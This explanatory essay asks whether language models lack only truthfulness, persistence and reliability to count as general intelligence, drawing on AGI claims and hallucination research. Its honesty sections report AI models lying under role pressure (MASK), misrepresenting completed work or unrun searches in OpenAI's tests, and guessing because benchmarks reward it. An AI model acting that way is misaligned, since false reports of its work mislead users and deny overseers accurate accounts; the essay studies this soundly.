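# General intelligence in language models, and whether truthfulness, persistence and reliability are enough for it

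## The claim that language models lack only reliability

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which now also write software, draft contracts, help to prove mathematical results and operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. Some of the people who build and sell the models say that they have general intelligence, meaning the ability to do well over a wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is this ability in a machine. Many users are more cautious. They think the models already have the breadth, but state falsehoods, give up or forget, and do a task well on one occasion and badly on the next. In their view, fixing those faults would produce AGI.

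### What a model is, and what surrounds it

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine how the program turns the text it has received into a guess about what comes next. Engineers start with random values and adjust them by training the model in stages.

In the first stage, pre-training, the program learns to predict text. It receives part of a passage from a huge collection of books, web pages and computer code, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats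 this over trillions of tokens. Grammar alone won't get the penalty very low. To continue a chemistry textbook well, the program needs something that functions like knowledge of chemistry. But the penalty depends on what the writer of the passage wrote, whether or not it was true.

A model that has only been pre-trained will continue any text in any manner, and may follow a question with five more questions. Companies therefore train it further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Some of this later training aims to improve skill. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used reinforcement learning to teach its model GPT-6 Astra to carry out longer and longer tasks.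 Another part, called alignment training, shapes what a model tends to do, including when it refuses a request or admits that it doesn't know. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026) lists pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment as the lines of research behind the model.

Users rarely interact with a language model alone. A company can add a filter, a separate check that blocks some inputs or outputs without changing the model. Safeguards of this general kind keep the public from using everything a model can do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that both versions of Astra that OpenAI released block the most advanced cyber capabilities, but that a small group of trusted testers are still allowed to use them.

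A model also runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. On its own, a model returns some text and stops. A harness reads a command in that text, runs it and calls the model again with the result, perhaps hundreds of times. Developers improve models and harnesses separately. Along with Astra, for example, OpenAI released a faster version of Codex, its harness for programming and computer use. The harness can greatly affect a model's performance. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one setup and 99.9 per cent in another that preserved its reasoning between moves. Business Standard (2026) pointed out that the model was the same in both runs. Anyone who says that a model forgets or gives up therefore has to say which harness it was running in.

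### The informal idea of general intelligence

Most people who speak of general intelligence are contrasting it with narrow ability, such as that of a program that can only play chess. A person who plays chess can also cook, settle a quarrel and learn to keep accounts. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term AGI in 1997, and it caught on in the 2000s as a name for machines with competence across many domains.

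Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), treats generality and skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He also finds that the meaning of "AGI" has drifted, with many people now using it to mean a machine that surpasses humans, and some to mean one that is conscious.

Whether machines have reached AGI depends on the definition. Musser writes that by some of the older definitions they did so several years ago, and by others they still lack essential faculties. Some people have also long suspected that the standard is changed on purpose. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) recounts the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people redraw the border of real intelligence whenever a machine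 crosses it. Chess was treated as a test of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and it mattered much less afterwards. The suspicion is fair, but a machine's success at chess may also have taught people that the game needed less general intelligence than they had supposed.

### The argument in four steps

Written out, the claim that models lack only reliability looks like this:

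1. Language models already have roughly human breadth. Among the cognitive tasks that people do, there are few at which a model never succeeds.
2. What still separates the models from general intelligence is that they assert false things, that they abandon tasks or forget what they learned, and that their success is uneven.
3. Developers can mend these faults.
4. So developers can build a model that has general intelligence, and they will have done so once the faults are gone.

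People seldom make this whole claim at once, but one commenter comes very close. He was replying to *AGI is Here* (2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and its risks. He writes that "the raw intelligence is sufficient at this point", but that the models are weak in long-term coherence and in continual learning (the ability to keep learning while in use). He expects a good enough scaffold (another word for a harness) to approximate both. His list covers giving up and forgetting, but not false statements. Other users in the thread complain about those, and one says that the models claim success after every prompt, whatever has happened.

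The best-known advocate of the first premise is Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In Musser's article, he now suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to an unlimited range of other tasks. Musser notes that this is not true of people, since some patients with brain damage lose their words but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models are built differently, with no clear separation between their linguistic and reasoning abilities. His argument concerns range, the set of tasks on which a model succeeds at least sometimes. It gives no reason to expect success every time, and the second premise is supposed to fill that gap.

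The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which implies that models lack only truthfulness, persistence and reliability. Hardly anyone denies that models have these three faults, but people dispute whether the list is complete. Evidence that it is complete can only accumulate slowly, as people examine failures and find that each one fits the list, whereas a single important failure that doesn't fit would refute the claim.

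Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, may have found gaps other than unreliability. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), an issue of his newsletter One Useful Thing, he describes several substantial jobs that he gave to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2. He calls the model "almost" AGI and finds that its gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations (plausible false statements that a model presents as fact). When he asked for an online version of a famously hard literature course, the model first produced a joyless fifteen-week course site with tests, though he and other AI systems found no major errors in it. The model had found none of the course's problems itself, but fixed them within minutes once he pointed them out. It also wrote him a research paper with a clever design, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and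 never cut anything.

If Mollick is right, the third premise is coming true but the second is turning out false, because the old faults are shrinking and poor judgement remains. One could still count poor judgement as uneven success, but the term would then cover every possible shortcoming, and the premise would mean only that models will be generally intelligent when they stop falling short. Mollick's evidence is also only one expert's experience with a handful of projects, and he admits that he can't always tell a weakness of the model from a difference in taste or from his own vague instructions.

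The third premise matters less to the argument than its news coverage suggests. If the first two are true, a model as broad as today's but without the three faults would have general intelligence, whether or not anyone ever builds it. The third premise adds that someone can build it. So a falling error rate is good evidence that AGI is near for someone who accepts the second premise, but much weaker evidence for someone who doesn't.

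### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for a result if the result never comes without it, and sufficient if the result always comes with it. Electric current is necessary for a desk lamp to light, but not sufficient, because the bulb may have burnt out. Current, a working bulb and a closed switch are together sufficient, but the switch is not necessary, since an electrician could wire the bulb straight to the mains.

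The claim is that the breadth language models already have, combined with truthfulness, persistence and reliability, is enough for general intelligence. Truthfulness here means not asserting what is false. Persistence means continuing a task, retaining what was learned or keeping a goal over time. Reliability is the probability of performing as required over a stated set of tasks, under stated conditions.

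Most critics instead argue that something is necessary for general intelligence. One of the LessWrong commenters holds that an AI system is narrow if there is any computer task that a typical person can do and it can't. Another reports that the models still fail to follow clearly written, numbered instructions. Someone who believes that language models lack only reliability can accept both points, because he agrees that today's models fall short. He says that they will stop falling short when somebody fixes them.

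An objection that general intelligence requires something more counts against the claim only if truthfulness, persistence and reliability would not bring that thing with them. In Musser's article, Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness says that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire Internet. It would be more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a research field, has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. These objections are relevant because a model might make no errors and persist indefinitely, yet still need to read that much and lack creativity. However, they are remarks to a journalist rather than findings, and it is questionable whether the amount a capable system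 had to read should matter.

The most common defence of the models, that people make mistakes too, also concerns necessity. It implies that general intelligence does not require perfect truthfulness or reliability, which is plausible, since people are the standard example of general intelligence. But a stronger version of the defence, that a being can have general intelligence while erring and forgetting as much as the models do, contradicts the second premise. If it is true, those faults are not what separates the models from general intelligence, so either something else separates them or AGI already exists.

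### What Brockman and Huang said about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 two prominent executives more or less took the last of these positions. OpenAI released Astra on the 3rd, after what it described as its largest training run, and its president, Greg Brockman, briefed reporters. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that he imagined people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI was created, and said: "I think it might be about this model." He went further in a remark quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* (2026): "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

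Some headlines wrongly turned this into a declaration by OpenAI. Business Standard notes that the company made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. OpenAI did claim in writing that Astra is the most intelligent and aligned model in the world, with the best results so far in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity and several other fields. *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* (2026), in the Swiss newspaper Blick, reports that Brockman sidestepped a reporter's question about whether OpenAI had now officially declared AGI. He replied that AGI is not a sharp threshold that one could measure mathematically. A few days before the launch, Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

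OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Of the company's own tests, GDPval, which uses tasks from 44 occupations, comes closest to that definition. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) points out that Astra's launch materials contained no GDPval result. OpenAI therefore did not demonstrate that Astra meets the charter's definition. The omission doesn't show that Astra would have scored badly, and a high score would not have been enough to show that it meets the definition, because GDPval sets single tasks and not whole jobs that last for months.

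Under OpenAI's earlier contract with Microsoft, its largest partner, certain payments to Microsoft were to end once OpenAI reached AGI. A revision in October 2025 added a panel of experts to verify any formal declaration that it had done so. In April 2026 the two companies changed the terms so that the payments run through 2030 regardless of technological progress. Brockman told reporters in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

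Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, put it more bluntly in a September message on X to the OpenAI team: "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived" (quoted in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, 2026). The message also mentions the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors on which OpenAI trained Astra and the 400,000 to follow. Huang sells those processors, and TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) treats the post largely as an advertisement. He had already said in March, well before Astra was a product, that AGI had effectively arrived, and shortly before the September post he had said that the term doesn't matter.

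A motive to exaggerate does not make a statement false. The larger problem is that there is little to check, because neither statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar complaint about Huang, and added that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle games on which Astra did so well, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

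Blick describes Brockman's case as practical: a single system now solves hard scientific problems and also does ordinary office work, through the same screens and menus that people use. This is the argument's first premise, about breadth. Fried cautioned in reply that nobody yet knew how well Astra could do such work in the real world without critical errors. That caution concerns the second premise.

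The dispute continued after Astra. By late November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI #197* (2026) that it had the intelligence but was less useful than its predecessor in many ways. His judgment repeats the second premise. On 22 November Elon Musk announced on X that not merely AGI but superintelligence had arrived, after an Anthropic researcher reported that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself under all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. LeCun's reply concerns the speed of learning, and it is not obvious that a more truthful or more persistent model would learn any faster.

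### "AGI is Here" and the minimum version

*AGI is Here* made a fuller case half a year before the Astra launch. Its author, who appears in the comments as Gordon, wrote it in February 2026, a little over two weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 on the same day. He asked himself what he would have expected of AGI in 2018, before modern language models, and listed four requirements. It should be able to think, including in novel ways, and to plan actions that nobody had planned before. It should also achieve goals, including intermediate ones it sets for itself, and be flexible enough to make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a person can do.

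He considers it hard to deny that the two models meet the first three criteria. He treats the fourth as debatable, because a model can't make a peanut butter sandwich, but he attributes that to the harness rather than the model. He thinks that with a few weeks of work and some advances in robotics, the existing models could make sandwiches, though they would need an absurd amount of computation. He concedes that what most people mean by AGI includes continuous learning, full perception and a robot body, and that the models of February did not completely have any of these. He therefore calls them "minimum viable AGI", meaning AI just general enough to deserve the label, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that is worth releasing.

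The fourth criterion asks for a meaningful *attempt*. A system can satisfy it while failing often, so on this definition AGI doesn't require high reliability, and the argument doesn't need the claim that reliability is all that's missing. Someone who requires success will accept the same facts about Opus 4.6 and deny the conclusion. The argument about harnesses is more useful because it bears on the third premise. If forgetting and stalling come from the surrounding software, developers can fix them without a new kind of model. The commenters disagree about this. One holds that continual learning depends on architecture, that neither larger models nor summaries of earlier work will provide it, and that a fix could take six months or six years. Another suspects that notes a model keeps for itself, together with groups of models that check one another, already provide a weak version of it.

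Gordon says in the comments that he was not trying to make a rigorous argument and that readers should take the post as the judgement of someone who has followed the subject for 25 years. His evidence is that he writes code with the models every day, rates them above a junior engineer, and can leave them to run for hours or even days on tasks with clear, measurable objectives. He also gives them several hundred lines of standing instructions, and admits that he fills in gaps and that the models often make mistakes on a first pass. Several readers reply that companies have trained these systems hardest on coding, and that they are much less competent in other fields. One of these readers, who had been struggling to get sections of books extracted and reformatted, suggests that Gordon has mistaken a model "plus a LW user piloting it patiently" for an AGI. Gordon answers that a junior engineer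 needs correcting too. That is true, but it compares the models with a beginner in one trade, whereas his fourth criterion concerned most of the tasks a person can do.

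## Truthfulness, and how it differs from knowledge

The complaint on LessWrong that language models always claim success could refer to several different faults. A model may have misjudged its own work, detected the failure but reported success anyway, or only expressed more confidence than was justified. People tend to call all of these untruthfulness, but fixing one may not fix the others.

### One question, several answers

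Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai, who works at OpenAI, wrote *Probabilistic and On-Line Methods in Machine Learning* at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. ChatGPT gave the right university, but the wrong year (2002) and a plausible but wrong title about boosting and online algorithms. DeepSeek's model gave another wrong title, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007.

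An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so all three answers were untruthful. An answer is honest if the speaker believes it. Since it sounds odd to speak of a program's beliefs, a workable substitute is the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it either way. By that standard, ChatGPT's answer may well have been honest. An answer can also be truthful but dishonest. For example, if a user instructs a model that consistently gives a wrong title to lie, it might pick a different title that happens to be the real one.

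Informativeness is how much an answer tells the person who asked. "Something to do with machine learning" is true and helps a little.

| Answer | What the model believes | Truthful? | Honest? | Informative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real title | The real title | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A wrong title | The same wrong title | No | Yes | It misleads |
| The real title, meant as a lie | A wrong title | Yes | No | Yes |
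| "Something to do with machine learning" | The real title | Yes | Yes | A little |
| "I don't know" | Nothing definite | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I don't know" | The real title | No, though most tests count it as truthful | No | No |

Accuracy and calibration are properties of a set of answers. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model offers a hundred dissertation titles and says of each, "I'm about 20 per cent sure". It is well calibrated if roughly twenty of them are right, even though it is wrong about four times out of five.

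On a test of 100 questions, let *R* be the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *A* the number of abstentions, where the model declines to answer. Accuracy is then *R* percent, but the number of truthful responses is *R* + *A*, or 100 − *W*. A developer can therefore raise truthfulness by turning wrong answers into right ones, which takes knowledge or skill, or into abstentions, which may take neither.

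### The model that never answers

*Truthful AI* (Owain Evans and colleagues, 2021) proposed that society hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty. The reason was largely practical, since an outsider can check a statement against the world, whereas checking honesty requires knowing what the system believes. The proposed standard allows some errors, and mainly requires systems to avoid statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this.

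In the same year Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Evans published a test called TruthfulQA. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance, that some people get wrong because of a superstition or a common misconception. The best model they tried was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people. Larger models were generally less truthful. This fits how pre-training works, since a model that imitates human text better also imitates popular mistakes better.

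Lin and her colleagues counted any answer as truthful if it avoided asserting something false, including "I have no comment". A program that gave that answer to every question would score 100 per cent, higher than both the models and the people they tested. They knew this and scored informativeness separately. The same problem affects any rule against false assertions, because a speaker can satisfy it by asserting nothing.

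### How pre-training produces falsehoods

Popular misconceptions can't explain every hallucination, such as when DeepSeek's model wrongly put Kalai at Harvard. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training would produce such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

They begin with the set of all plausible statements and divide it into valid statements, *V*, and errors, *E*. A pre-trained model gives each statement a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to statements in *E*. The next step turns the model into a judge of other people's statements. Imagine a quiz in which half of the items come from the training text, and are therefore valid, and half are errors picked at random. The judge accepts an item if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai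 and colleagues call this quiz Is-It-Valid, and write err_iiv for the share of items that the judge gets wrong. They then prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration.

The judge can go wrong by accepting errors. If it accepts a tenth of all the possible errors, each of those has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model will produce one of them more than a tenth of the time. The judge can also go wrong by rejecting valid statements. Suppose it rejects statements that make up a tenth of the training text. A calibrated model also puts about a tenth of its probability below the cut-off. Most of that tenth must be on errors, because there are few valid statements below the cut-off and each gets 1/|*E*| at most. The factor of two appears because each kind of item makes up only half of the quiz, so a model that misjudges 10 per cent of the quiz will produce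 errors at least 20 per cent of the time, less the two corrections. The first correction is tiny for a question such as a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

The second correction, δ, is the gap between the share of training text above the cut-off and the share of the model's probability above it. Measuring it is like checking whether it rained as often as a weather forecaster expected on the days when she thought rain likely. Pre-training tends to close the gap. If the model gives too little probability to the statements above the cut-off, training will scale those probabilities up together, because doing so lowers the −log *p* penalty. A model that has learned the distribution of language well is therefore calibrated in this limited sense, and a calibrated model has to make errors wherever it can't tell valid statements from invalid ones.

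Often it can't, because some facts follow no pattern. Knowing every other birthday wouldn't help anyone work out Kalai's. For such facts the theory gives a bound in terms of the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. Einstein's birthday appears many times, while an ordinary person's may appear only in an obituary.

The argument concerns facts the model never saw, rather than facts it saw once and forgot, and it uses Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in her net, then about 20 per cent of her further catches will belong to species she hasn't caught before. Likewise, if 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training text are the only ones about that person, then about 20 per cent of further birthday questions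 will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. The model has no information about those birthdays, but it imitates text whose writers usually state a date, so it states one too and is nearly always wrong.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as a hallucination rate of at least 20 per cent on birthdays. The theorem subtracts several terms from that figure, including one of (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum is about 18 per cent with a hundred million examples and about 8 per cent with one million. The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others, which is closer to true of birthdays than of most facts.

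Other hallucinations come from lack of skill. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten independent trials. Its training text contained everything it needed to answer correctly. But such models receive the word as tokens, for example D, EEP, SEE and K, and V3 handled the letters inside them badly. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one D. Better reasoning fixed this error, but it could not have helped with the birthday question, where the only truthful answer was to admit ignorance.

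### Why guessing survives later training

Developers could use later training to teach a model to make that admission, and to some extent they do. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations still persist because of how people grade models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses gains about ten points and loses none for its roughly 3,640 false answers. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will rank above the one that abstains when it lacks the answer.

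The same incentive holds at every level of confidence. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its rubric might still rate an admission of ignorance below a decent answer containing a hallucination. Developers who tune their models to score well on these benchmarks will tend to produce models that guess. This conclusion is inferred from the incentives, not tested by experiment. A company can also train its model to hold back when unsure and accept a lower rank, as OpenAI's results below show.

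The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a test-taker would do best to answer whenever she was more than two-thirds sure.

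| Chance of being right | Ordinary grading | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80 per cent sure should answer at the first three settings and abstain at the last. Ordinary grading never gives it a reason to abstain. The instructions should state the threshold so that the model doesn't have to guess how cautious to be. The same model can then do best at every setting by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An examiner can check it from right and wrong answers alone, without asking the model to state its confidence.

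Some newer tests do penalize falsehoods heavily. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a benchmark of legal work whose main measure gives no credit to work with a serious factual error, such as a made-up citation. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. But a submission has to meet every requirement to pass, so one that leaves a gap and admits it would presumably fail too.

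### Fewer errors with the same knowledge

OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions with one right answer each.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Truthful (right or abstained) | 74% | 25% |
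| Right, among questions attempted | 46% | 24% |

The last two rows follow from the others. The older model scores two points higher on an ordinary leaderboard, but the newer one made about a third as many errors, almost entirely because it abstained more often. Wrong answers fell by 49 points, abstentions rose by 51, and right answers fell by 2. The drop in errors therefore doesn't show that the newer model knew more. It may have known slightly less, or the older model may have got its lead from lucky guesses.

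However, the newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, seems to have abstained more often when its answer was likely to be wrong. If o4-mini had refused to answer a random half of the questions, it would have answered about 12 per cent of them all correctly and about 37 per cent incorrectly. The newer model answered 22 per cent correctly and only 26 per cent incorrectly. The comparison is rough because these are different models.

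With a threshold of 0.5, where each error loses one point, the newer model would score −4 per hundred questions and the older one −51. The program that always answers "I don't know" would score 0, higher than both. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because nobody had told them about a penalty, and they might have answered more cautiously if somebody had.

### The question database with a calculator

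Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates, provided the entries in its database are correct. The database stores questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and an attached calculator works out well-formed sums such as 3 + 8. The program replies "I don't know" to anything else. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim, made by many writers, that hallucination is inevitable.

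The inequality still holds for this program, but the program's distribution of outputs looks nothing like human language, so δ is large and the inequality no longer guarantees a minimum error rate. Hallucination is therefore inevitable only for a model that closely matches the distribution of human language and can't always tell valid outputs from errors. Later training can move a model away from that distribution by teaching it to abstain.

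The database also shows that truthfulness implies little about intelligence. It is perfectly truthful, and within its small domain it is also accurate and informative, which makes it better than the program with no comment. It never fails at a question it attempts. But nobody would call it generally intelligent, because it can do only what its builders built it to do.

Someone who believes that models lack only truthfulness, persistence and reliability can accept all of this, since he never said that truthfulness alone is enough, and the database lacks the breadth he attributes to language models. But the database is truthful because its range is small, and that creates a difficulty for him. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work on a related trade-off by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. For broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its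 training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full variety of valid ones. These theorems concern the variety of statements, not the range of tasks, so they don't refute the claim about general intelligence. But they make it unsafe to assume that a broad model will keep its breadth as it becomes more truthful, so a developer has to check what the model has stopped attempting after any gain in truthfulness.

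### Honesty under pressure

All the measures so far compare a model's statements with the facts, but Richard Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compared them with the model's beliefs. They put a model under pressure to say something false, for instance by giving it the role of a spokesman with something to hide. Separately, they asked it about the same fact in neutral ways and took a consistent reply as its belief. They counted a statement that contradicted this belief as a lie, and scored accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the facts.

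The larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Leading models that did well on existing tests of truthfulness often lied when Ren and colleagues pressed them. A customer who questions a company's chatbot may not realise that it is playing a spokesman, whereas a theatre audience knows that it is watching actors. Even if one calls the model's behaviour acting rather than lying, greater knowledge did not remove it, and teaching a model an answer it already has would not help.

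OpenAI has since run its own tests, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that are closer to everyday work. In one, examiners gave models coding tasks chosen to tempt them into false reports, then looked for claims about actions they had not completed or checks they had not made. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In another test, the models needed a search tool that was unavailable, and Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standing instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

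Unlike MASK, these tests don't first establish what the model believes. But a model that reports a search it never ran has a record of its own actions in its context, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the false report. These tests are also the closest to the LessWrong complaint about models that always claim success. According to OpenAI's evidence, the fault became much rarer between two models released in the same year.

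### Astra's hallucination rates

OpenAI's launch page gives only one hallucination rate for each model, 4.2 per cent for Astra and 12.2 per cent for Sol, on an "internal hallucination benchmark". It is not clear what that benchmark contains. The page also describes a test of misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities, on which Astra did about three times better than Sol. The ratio of the two published rates is 2.9, which suggests that they come from that test, though OpenAI doesn't say so. If they do, the 4.2 per cent measures what Astra says about itself and is little guide to how often it makes errors about facts such as people's dissertations or birthdays.

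OpenAI also changed the figures on the day of the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Early in the afternoon of 3 September the rates were 4.2 and 12.2 per cent. By 5.20 p.m. they were 2 and 9.4 per cent, and by the following evening OpenAI had restored the original figures. The company told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made corrections to publish its best estimate. Some of the other changes that day favoured its competitors, which is weak evidence that OpenAI was not only trying to make its own results look better.

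A variation of a few points matters little in a score of 60 per cent, but it is as large as Astra's entire published rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford complained to Forlini that the system card gives hardly any details of the benchmark, not even the number of test items. With 200 items, chance alone would leave an uncertainty of nearly three points on either side of 4.2 per cent, but with 5,000 items it would leave only about half a point. The improvement is more believable than either rate, because Astra was well ahead of Sol in both versions of the figures.

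Other tests had similar results. OpenAI tested Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and found that Astra made substantially fewer errors and was much less likely to repeat the flagged one. OpenAI picked these conversations because they provoke hallucinations, so it warns that the error rates don't apply to normal use.

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, reports that on its benchmark AA-Omniscience the hallucination rate fell from 92 per cent for Sol to 51 per cent for Astra at maximum effort. Veja's *Astra*, an article in a Brazilian magazine, explains that the test is deliberately difficult and that the rate concerns what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Astra still invents an answer in about half of those cases, while Sol did so nearly every time. This doesn't mean that half of what Astra says is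 false, because the rate leaves out the questions that the model gets right. In the notation used earlier, the rate is roughly *W*/(*W* + *A*). Applied to the SimpleQA results, it would be 99 per cent for o4-mini, which was wrong on 75 per cent of all questions, and 33 per cent for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

Astra's accuracy on the same benchmark also rose by 4 points, so the improvement did not come only from declining to answer more often. Still, this gain in knowledge was modest compared with the very large drop in hallucinations. On the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, science, programming and knowledge, the two models are almost level, at 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol on the launch page. Astra improved greatly on some individual tests, such as advanced mathematics, but Live Science lists others on which it got worse. The fall in hallucinations was therefore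 a poor guide to Astra's general progress as measured by the index.

### What greater truthfulness shows about intelligence

A model's error rate may fall because it has learned more facts or because it reasons better, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it counted letters. Either would be a gain in ability, but it would also raise the number of right answers, which can be measured directly. If that number stays the same, the model has replaced errors with abstentions, and what this shows depends on how it chose which questions to decline. Declining every question about birthdays requires only a simple rule, which the model might have learned because its trainers noticed that such questions led to errors.

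Such a rule doesn't help with questions unlike any the trainers anticipated. For those, the model has to estimate from what it knows whether its answer is likely to be right. A model that can do this across many subjects has an ability that the database with the calculator lacks. The database returns "I don't know" whenever it finds no matching entry, even if the question is an easy one in unfamiliar words. A gain in truthfulness is strong evidence about intelligence only when it comes from this ability to judge one's own answers. The ability is also useful for almost everything else, such as deciding when to look something up, run a check or ask for help.

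One could test whether a model declines only the questions it can't answer by asking it the same new questions twice, first allowing it to abstain and then telling it to guess. Suppose two models each decline 50 questions out of 100. When told to guess at those 50, one gets 3 right and the other gets 25. The first had mostly declined questions it couldn't answer, while the second had withheld 25 correct answers. The published hallucination rates, including Astra's, do not distinguish between these cases.

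Some evidence suggests that models have part of this ability. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Kadavath and others, which found that a model's internal activity and its replies about its own knowledge both help predict whether its answer is correct. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, but less so after later training. However, predicting one's own success is easier on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, because the possible answers are given.

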